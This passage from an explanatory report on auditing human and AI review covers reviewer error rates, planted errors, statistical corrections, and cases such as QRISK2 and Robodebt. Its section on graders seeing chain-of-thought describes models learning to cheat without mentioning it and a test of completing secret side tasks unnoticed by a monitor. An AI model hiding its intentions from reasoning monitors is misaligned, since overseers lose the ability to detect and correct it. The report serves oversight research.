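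Specificity did move closer to its true value in this example. Defenders of the method had claimed that it typically gave less biased estimates of specificity than growing the microbe in a laboratory, but Hadgu disputes this. An evaluator who doesn't know the true values, however, can't tell which revised figure has improved.

The same calculation works for the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, where the written definition covers 60 of the 100 harmful ones. Two reviewers judge every output independently, each with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, measured against that definition.

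| | Both flag | They disagree | Both pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered harmful outputs (60) | 48.6 | 10.8 | 0.6 |
| Omitted harmful outputs (40) | 0.1 | 3.8 | 36.1 |
| Harmless outputs (900) | 2.2 | 85.5 | 812.3 |

The reviewers disagree on about 100 outputs. If a perfect arbiter settles them all, agreement rises from 90% to 100%, but the arbiter never sees the about 37 harmful outputs that both reviewers passed or the two harmless ones that both flagged. If the arbiter instead checked a random 100 of the 849 outputs that both reviewers passed, about four would be harmful, and the organisation would learn that its review misses a serious number of harmful outputs.

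Re-examining only the failures has a similar bias. The single reviewer in the original example flagged 101 outputs, 45 of them harmless. Rechecking only the flagged outputs removes those 45 and lowers the reported rate of harm from 10.1% to 5.6%, although the true rate is 10%. Anthropic's follow-up was one-sided in the same way, because it included only staff whose survey answers implied a higher risk.

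It is fine to investigate disagreements to learn their causes. The *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* used extra laboratory tests to do this, but did not use the results to recalculate the performance of the panel, which tests fluid from infected joints. Like Alkhattab and Bokhary, *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* recommends reporting results as agreement where no trustworthy reference exists.

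### Three mistyped verdicts

A few corrections can change kappa a lot when the sample is small. In another part of their study, Zavattari and colleagues had the second annotator judge 60 episodes without knowing which version of the agent had produced them. Kappa between the annotator and the automatic rule was 0.791. Three of the verdicts were later found to be typing errors, where the annotator had meant "yes" but pressed "n". Correcting them raised kappa to 0.921.

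The published figures are consistent with agreement rising from 55 to 58 of the 60 episodes. With so few episodes, the 95% interval around the original 0.791 is wide, roughly 0.62 to 0.97, and already included the corrected value. Zavattari and colleagues published both figures and kept a record of the changes, so readers can decide how much weight to give the correction. Because a typing error can produce a match as easily as a mismatch, such a correction is fair only if somebody also checks the agreements for errors.

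### When the audit is at fault

Errors in an audit can be as hard to notice as errors in the review it checks. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tested five AI safety benchmarks on two models by editing the questions. Scores should barely change when an edit affects only the formatting, but on some benchmarks they should change a lot when an edit reverses the right answer. The audit's own programs had five kinds of fault, none of them visible in the final numbers.

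In one case, an edit to the formatting never reached the models on two benchmarks. The team had updated one program that prepares the questions but not the separate one that scores them, so every "edited" question was identical to the original, which would make any model look insensitive to the edit. In another case, the program for a test of stereotyping had marked the stereotyped sentence in each pair as the correct answer. One model's score of 0.99 looked like excellent fairness, but it meant the model had preferred the stereotype almost every time.

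A third fault arose during a repair. A new scoring program searched the 50 most likely continuations of the model's answer for the words corresponding to the labels "toxic" and "non-toxic". It usually found neither, so it gave the same default verdict, and the measured effect of formatting dropped to exactly zero. The team noticed the fault only when it inspected the underlying probabilities.

Li and colleagues then applied six checks to each of the ten combinations of model and benchmark. No combination passed all six, but none could have, because two of the checks existed only as proposals. This result is therefore not evidence against the benchmarks, and a single case study can't establish how common such faults are. The practical recommendation is to publish a history of the audit's own errors, with each entry giving the wrong number as it first appeared, how somebody found the fault,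 whether an earlier fix had introduced it, and how much correcting it changed the result. This takes little work if the team keeps notes during the audit, but the history is hard to reconstruct afterwards.

### Planting known errors

A seeded error is a mistake that the organisers place in the material on purpose. Since they know where it is, they can measure directly how often reviewers catch it.

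Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, planted errors in a paper about an AI system's research and gave eight people up to an hour to find them. All eight had the paper and the code, and four also had an AI assistant that could search the system's complete records. The people without the assistant reported 21 problems, only one of which matched a planted error. Those with it reported 33, of which 14 matched. Judged only by the number of problems it reported, more than five per person, the group without the assistant would have seemed to be reviewing effectively.

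The abstract describes this as finding 14 times as many valid errors, but the weaker group had only one success, and a second would have halved the ratio. Some of the other 20 comments may also have been correct, because the paper could have contained real errors that nobody had planted.

Queen and colleagues used the same method to test AI auditors. They altered 25 of 50 claims to make the results look better than they were. The best auditor had an F1 score of 0.965 out of 1 with access to the system's records, but 0.268 with only the report. An organisation could run a similar comparison to find out whether its reviewers have enough evidence.

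Seeding takes more planted errors than people tend to expect. If a reviewer catches 18 of 20, the 95% interval for the catch rate runs from 70% to 97%. With 90 of 100, it narrows to 83% to 94%. Someone has to write each realistic error, reviewers spend time on it, and someone has to remove it before the material goes into use. Planting too many also distorts the measurement, because people miss a smaller share of errors when errors are common.

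The main weakness of planting errors is that people plant the ones they can think of. In the 1,000-output example, planted errors based on the written definition would leave out the same type of harm that the definition leaves out. Errors taken from past incidents or complaints, or written by somebody who has not read the definition, are better.

Planted errors can test the standard as well as the reviewer. Barres and colleagues wrote 690 versions of their simulated workdays in which the agent deliberately did something wrong, and confirmed that each failed the checks it was supposed to fail. About 41 of the benchmark's 566 checks caught none of these errors, so the test gives no evidence that those 41 can catch a mistake.

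### Reviewing accepted outputs again

Errors that two judges share can be found only if someone rechecks outputs that both accepted. According to the FDA, estimates of sensitivity and specificity are unbiased only if the recheck uses a true reference standard and includes at least some cases on which the first two methods agreed. For AI outputs, this means drawing a random sample of both passed and flagged outputs, mixing them, and giving them to someone who can't see the earlier verdicts.

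The second reviewer also needs to ask whether an output could hurt somebody. In the 1,000-output example, the first reviewer passed 899 outputs, and a random 200 of these would contain about ten harmful ones. A second reviewer using the same written definition would recognise only one or two of the ten, but one who asks about harm has a chance of finding the rest. Reviewing these 200 again adds a fifth to the cost of reviewing all 1,000 once, or more if the second reviewer is a specialist.

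The precision of the estimate depends partly on how the organisers divide the sample. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* simulated audits of a model's answers to 8,000 exam questions, grouped by how confident the model was. With 200 checks divided equally among the groups, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.6 percentage points. When the checks were divided in proportion to group size, the error was 2.5 points, slightly better than the roughly 2.8 expected from a plain random sample. The equal split did worse because the model was highly confident about most answers, so too many checks went to small groups. Reviewers looking for rare errors may still want to oversample a small group, such as outputs just below a threshold. Halving the typical error takes about four times as many checks.

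With reference answers for the sample, the organisers can also calculate reviewers' accuracy separately for cases where the machine was right and cases where it was wrong. This would distinguish the two people who each overrode the machine 100 times, since one corrected 90% of its errors and the other 10%. It would also reveal a drop in corrections like the one Shi and colleagues found when people had AI help.

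The difficulty is finding enough machine errors. If the machine is wrong 5% of the time, a random sample of 200 cases contains about ten errors. A reviewer who corrects five of them has a true correction rate somewhere between 24% and 76%. Finding 100 machine errors would take about 2,000 cases with reliable reference answers, unless the organisers add known errors.

Splitting the results by type of case can be just as useful, because an overall rate can hide low agreement on one type. In *CoworkerBench*, human reviewers and the AI judge agreed 93.1% of the time overall. The rate was 93.6% for most answers, but only 81.7% where the question was whether the agent had kept a confidence.

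### Correcting for known reviewer error

If an organisation knows how often its reviewers err, it can correct the rate they report. The standard method is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978. This is the same correction as in the 1,000-output example, but *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) writes it in terms of specificity. If reviewers flag a share p of outputs, with sensitivity s and specificity c, the estimated true share of bad outputs is

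θ = (p + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

Suppose reviewers flag 14% of outputs, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. Then θ is (0.14 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.09/0.75, or 12%. In 1,000 outputs, reviewers would flag 96 of the 120 bad ones and 44 of the 880 good ones, for a total of 140.

The uncertainty in s and c carries over to the corrected rate. If the organisation measured them on 100 bad and 100 good outputs and then reviewed 1,000 more, the 95% interval for the corrected rate of 12% would run from about 6% to 18%. Reviewing a million outputs would narrow it only to between 7% and 17%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 outputs used to measure s and c.

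When bad cases are rare, specificity matters most. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI classifier to find pairs of peer-review comments that made similar points. The classifier recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. If it called 5% of a new set similar, correcting for these error rates would reduce that share to 2.2%. With one more mistake among the 94, the corrected share would be 0.9%. The paper allows for this by including the uncertainty of both rates in its intervals. It also states an untested assumption, that error rates measured on pairs involving AI reviews apply to pairs written by two people.

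*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives a more extreme case. If 0.1% of content breaks the rules, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags false. The correction removes this error exactly if both error rates are known, but few organisations could measure a false-positive rate that small. The rates also have to come from content similar to the content under review. If widely seen posts are harder to judge, rates from a convenient test set will give the wrong correction.

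The formula becomes unreliable when s + c is close to 1, since the judge is then hardly better than chance. If s + c − 1 is 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the reported rate becomes an error of ten points in the estimate. Reusing error rates is also risky. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that, on biology questions, one AI judge had an s + c − 1 of 0.38 for one model's answers but only 0.09 for another's. Applying the same error rates to both models could make the worse one look better, with a confidence interval that excluded the true value. Fiedler therefore recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model, which gives up much of the saving from using a judge.

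*Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an AI judge that caught only about a fifth of the types of defect in an AI agent's conversations. In one case the judge reported no defects, and the paper concludes that such a result can't put an upper limit on the true rate without human labels. This conclusion depends on the judge's sensitivity for those conversations being unknown. If the judge caught a fifth of the defects in them, finding none in 1,000 conversations would make a true rate above 1.5% unlikely. But a judge may miss exactly the kinds of defect that are present, and it would then report zero even if they were common.

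Calibrating an AI judge can also take more human labels than checking a model's answers directly. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, calibration needed fewer labels for only six of 56 pairs of model and judge on one set of exam questions, and for none on a harder set with images. One judge was 84% accurate, but calibrating it took four times as many human labels as a direct check. The model it judged was right 80.5% of the time, so a judge that approved every answer would have been almost as accurate.

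### When nobody knows the reviewers' error rates

All of this assumes that somebody's labels are correct. An appendix to *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* extends the correction to human reviewers who make mistakes. It uses the same formula, with the reviewers' sensitivity and specificity in place of the judge's. To measure these, the organisation needs a set of outputs that it has labelled more carefully, for example through a panel of experts. The appendix also covers AI judges calibrated on imperfect human labels, but that correction requires the human's and the judge's errors to be independent. The paper's experiments used exam questions with known answers, so they did not test the extension on real reviewers.

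If the reviewers' error rates are unknown, one label per output is generally not enough to determine the true rate. The 14% in the example could result from very different combinations of true rate and reviewer error.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True share of bad outputs if reviewers flag 14% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 14% |
| 80% | 95% | 12% |
| 50% | 95% | 20% |
| 80% | 90% | 6% |
| 90% | 86% | 0% |

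More reviews of the same kind would make the 14% more precise but would not show which row applies. Having several people label each output can help, but only with an assumption about how much their errors overlap. An expert panel measures reliability more directly, but it costs more and can miss the same things the reviewers miss, including anything the written definition leaves out.

An organisation that can do neither can still publish a range. If it is confident that its reviewers' sensitivity is between 50% and 90% and their specificity between 90% and 98%, a reported rate of 14% means that between 5% and 25% of the outputs are bad.

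## Correcting judgements after an input proves wrong

An organisation that knows its reviewers' error rates can estimate how many of its judgements are wrong, but not which ones. When someone discovers a wrong reference answer, threshold or definition, the organisation can usually narrow down which judgements may be wrong, because the fault affects only those that used it.

Suppose a company's reviewers check expense claims that an AI system has approved. In September an employee notices that the reviewers have been applying a hotel limit of $500 a night, although the company lowered it to $400 on 1 March. Since 1 March the reviewers have checked 20,000 claims, including 6,000 for hotels.

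The company stops using the old limit and works out what depended on it. This includes the judgements on the 6,000 hotel claims and anything based on them, such as a monthly error rate or a decision to review fewer claims. Because the old limit was too high, only approvals of nights that cost between $400 and $500 could change. The company searches the recorded prices and finds 450 such nights.

The next decision is which judgements a computer can redo and which need a person. A computer can confirm that all 450 claims exceed the limit. But if the policy allows exceptions when no cheaper room was available, a person has to review the claims again, because nobody asked about cheaper rooms while the prices seemed acceptable. Recomputing alone is enough when the error is in a number or a scoring program and the original outputs still exist, which is why Xiao and Cai could rescore models' unchanged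 answers. When a category is redefined, people usually have to reread the outputs.

Once the reviewers have redone the 450 claims, the company tells everyone who relied on the old verdicts, including the employees concerned, the finance department and whoever read the monthly error rate. If the faulty result was public, the correction has to be public too, as when OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. The company then records the old and new limits, the dates, how the employee found the mistake and which verdicts changed. It also keeps the original verdicts so that people can later tell whether approvals fell because the AI system got worse or because the limit changed.

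Correcting the judgements depends on what the reviewers recorded. At five minutes per claim, checking 450 claims takes less than 38 hours. If the reviewers had recorded only "approved", without the price, somebody would have to open all 6,000 hotel claims, which would take 500 hours. If they hadn't recorded the type of expense either, somebody would have to open all 20,000 claims, which would take almost 1,700 hours. If they hadn't recorded which limit they used, nobody would know whether some of them had switched to $400 on their own. A company without these records may be tempted to leave the old judgements alone or cancel them all.

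### Heart-risk scores in British general practice

QRISK2 is a formula that estimates a patient's chance of having a heart attack or stroke within ten years. Doctors use it to help decide whether to offer statins, which lower cholesterol. The software company TPP had built a QRISK2 calculator into SystmOne, its record system for general practices. In April 2016 TPP found that the calculator had been misreading patients' records, in some cases since 2009. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) attributes the errors to missing codes for some medical conditions and mistakes in translating other codes from one coding system to another.

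NHS England's letter to practices, which appears in Pulse's *In full*, explains that the fault affected scores only when the software filled in the calculator from the patient's record. If a doctor cleared the form and typed in the details, or used the online version, the score was right. Any practice could therefore have exposed the fault by entering the same patient both ways. But doctors had little reason to try this, because most errors were small and a score of 9% looks as plausible as 11%. Neither the letter nor the statement by the MHRA (2016), Britain's medicines regulator, explains how TPP noticed the problem after seven years.

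According to Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors*, pop-up messages warned doctors of possible inaccuracies for some months before TPP disabled its faulty calculator in May, on the MHRA's orders. The first lists of affected patients were also incomplete, going back only to October 2015. The final count was between 260,000 and 270,000 people, or about 100 per practice.

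TPP fixed the calculator and recalculated patients' scores. Most patients needed no change in treatment, so NHS England told doctors to start with those whose new score had crossed a treatment threshold.

| Priority | Current treatment | Original score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No statin | Below 20% | 20% or higher, or a condition that calls for statins anyway |
| 2 | No statin | Below 10% | 10% to 20% |
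| 3 | Statin | 10% or higher | Below 10% |
| 4 | High blood pressure, no medication for it | Below 20% | 20% or higher |

Doctors could use the new scores to decide what to do next, but not to judge what they should have done before, because TPP had calculated them from each patient's latest data. A patient whose score had risen from 8% in 2012 to 12% in 2016 might simply have grown older. The threshold for statins had also fallen from 20% to 10% in 2014, so even a correct score of 12% would not have led to a statin in 2012. Grant Ingrams, a doctor who spoke for the profession on IT, told Pulse that practices would have to ask whether they would have made a different decision at the time.

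Nobody could recover the right score for patients already taking statins, because the drug had lowered their cholesterol. A new score below 10% might mean that the patient had never needed the drug or that it was working. NHS England advised doctors to explain this uncertainty and let patients choose whether to stay on the drug or try going without it.

Pulse's *Half of practices haven’t begun reviews of incorrect QRISK scores* reports that about half of the 2,500 affected practices had not opened the lists they were sent. NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017) later offered practices £6.50 per affected patient, or £650 for a typical practice, paid for by TPP. In return, each practice had to review the records and sign a declaration of how many records it had reviewed and how many patients had needed a consultation. The deadline was 31 October 2017, 18 months after TPP had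 found the fault. A practice that did not send in the declaration risked having to return the money.

### Robodebt

Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments. Payments depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered a whole year. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the software spread the annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the agency asked the person to prove that they had not under-reported their income, and demanded repayment if they couldn't. As with Michigan's wage averaging, people with uneven earnings could appear to have hidden income.

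Unlike the heart-risk fault, officials knew about this one before the scheme began. The Department of Social Services had advised that using averages in this way was unlawful, but the proposal that went to ministers in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. The commission found that an official at the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, had intentionally misled colleagues at Social Services while the proposal was being prepared.

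People with old payslips could also show that the figures were wrong, and by the end of 2016 there was heavy public criticism. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, reviewed the scheme and concluded in April 2017 that it was operating lawfully. In 2023 a royal commission found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, so the review also had an input error. The Ombudsman's office could have obtained outside legal advice but didn't. The commission concluded that the Ombudsman's report had given the scheme a "veneer of legitimacy", according to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*.

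Also in 2017, the tribunal member Terry Carney ruled against the department in individual cases. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that the department kept averaging and did not appeal. An appeal would have made the cases public.

The scheme continued for almost two and a half years after the Ombudsman's report, until the government's chief legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, warned in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging broke the law. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia put the unlawful debts at at least $1.763 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people, an average of about $4,070 each. The government had collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them.

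Calculating the right debts would have required each person's actual pay for every fortnight. The government chose instead to cancel all debts that relied even partly on averaging and to refund what it had collected. Some of the people affected may have been overpaid, but cancelling the debts avoided hundreds of thousands of new reviews.

Even so, staff had to find the affected debts. *Services Australia's Income Compliance Program*, the Ombudsman's report on the correction (Manthorpe, 2021), found that the agency couldn't pause all debts of one type without slow manual work, so it risked collecting debts it should have left alone (quoted in InnovationAus). The agency also had no plan to contact people whose debts did not qualify for a refund. These people might have heard of the scandal without learning whether it affected them, so a correction should include a message to those whose result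 stands.

In June 2026 a court approved a further Robodebt settlement of $548.5 million. The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at over $2.4 billion, which is more than the debts it had wrongly claimed.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agencies document the assumptions, inputs and data sources behind such schemes, that important tribunal decisions be made public, and that a log be kept of what departments tell the Ombudsman during an investigation. In February 2023 the same agencies reported a different problem to the Ombudsman, about how they had divided people's income between payment periods before December 2020. Anderson (2023), in *Accountability in Action*, examined how the agencies were correcting this problem. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman’s investigation*, a press release on that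 report, advises agencies to collect complaints about the correction and report trends in them to senior managers.

### When graders could see a model's reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. Reviewers read this text, called the chain of thought, because it may reveal an intention to cheat. But training can make the text misleading. In reinforcement learning, a program or another model often grades each attempt. If this grader lowers the score when the reasoning mentions cheating, the model can improve its score either by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it.

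For this reason, Anthropic generally avoids training on the reasoning. But its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) disclosed that a technical error had exposed the reasoning to grading code in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error had affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

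Nobody knows how much the error changed the models. A grader that checks only whether a spreadsheet contains the right total would ignore the model's reasoning, so exposing the reasoning to it would do no harm. However, some of the graders were preference models, which score how good a response is and could have reacted to the reasoning. In one test, models try to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. In attempts with long reasoning, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, up from roughly zero for earlier models. Anthropic considers it plausible that the error affected the ability to keep secrets, but has not shown that it caused this increase.

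The error weakens any judgement in which reviewers took harmless-looking reasoning as a sign of harmless intentions. Rereading the transcripts can't correct such a judgement, because they don't contain what the model may have learned to leave out. Reviewers would need other evidence, such as the model's actions or a comparison with a version trained without the error. Judgements about later models may also be affected, because Anthropic uses transcripts from earlier models in the early training of new ones, which could pass on a habit of leaving things out.

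In 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the company's work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) recounts that METR sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, including that training had not penalised the model for writing about deception or other misbehaviour in its reasoning. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

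METR had asked for the evidence behind an assurance, as it did later with the staff survey, rather than discovering the problem in the training data. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests that Anthropic had been unclear internally about whether it wanted to avoid such training. METR also planned to interview staff who had not seen the company's answers, but had completed only one interview when it published. That employee's account did not substantially contradict the answers.

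In Anthropic's defence, its *Alignment Risk Update* relied little on reading the model's reasoning, as Redwood Research acknowledges. The report warns that this is not a reliable way to detect harmful intentions in general. It makes the narrower claim that a model needs to write down its reasoning to solve hard problems in many steps, so it would struggle to carry out a complicated plan without leaving traces. In one supporting test, Mythos Preview solved mathematics problems just as well when a paraphrase replaced its reasoning, which suggests that it was not hiding information in the exact wording. Redwood Research thinks that training on the reasoning mostly changes what a model tends to write, not what it can do without writing. If so, the error weakens Anthropic's narrower claim less than it would weaken a claim that the model's reasoning is honest.

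The reply therefore supports most of Anthropic's case for rating the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", but not the conclusions of anyone who relied more heavily on these models' reasoning. Anthropic also concedes that its errors, including this one, reflect a standard of rigour that would be too low for more capable models.

A simple check would probably have found the error. Redwood Research suggests looking at 100 random examples of exactly what the graders received. With 8% of episodes affected, about eight examples would contain reasoning, and the chance of seeing none is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about one in 4,000. But the person looking has to know that the reasoning shouldn't be there. The check would also have had less than a 1% chance of revealing a separate error in the training of Opus 4.6, which affected fewer than one episode in 10,000. For rare faults, Redwood Research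 proposes an automatic test that changes only the reasoning and checks whether the score changes. It guesses that a reasonably reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build, though it admits it is speculating about how Anthropic works.

### Who found the errors

In all three cases, people could see the fault fairly easily by comparing the input with something else, but it was hard to see otherwise.

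| | Heart-risk scores | Robodebt | Exposed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison that reveals the fault | The same patient entered by hand | Payslips, or the law | What the graders received against what they should have received |
| Who could have made it | Any practice, or TPP | Recipients, lawyers, tribunals, the Ombudsman | Anthropic's staff |
| Who brought it to light | TPP | Recipients and tribunals, then the Solicitor-General | Anthropic, and METR's questions in the 2025 case |

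Carney is a partial exception, since he found the fault in Robodebt during his ordinary work on a tribunal. But that work involves comparing a decision with the law and the evidence, whereas the scheme took the averaged figure as its starting point. The Ombudsman's office also tried to check the scheme from outside, but it relied on the people it was investigating for part of its information, and information is of little use as a check if those under review can decide what it contains.

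These cases can't show how often ordinary review catches a faulty input. If a doctor or clerk notices a wrong figure in its first week and someone corrects it, there is no inquiry or court case, so the public record consists mostly of errors that ordinary review missed.

Robodebt also shows that acting on an error can take longer than finding it. Officials had legal advice against averaging before the scheme started, but the agency was still using averaging five years later. The people who knew either could not stop the scheme or chose not to. Two of the Royal Commission's recommendations address this. One would give frontline staff a better way to report problems to management, and the other would set up a system to bring important tribunal decisions to senior officials' attention, whether or not anyone appeals.
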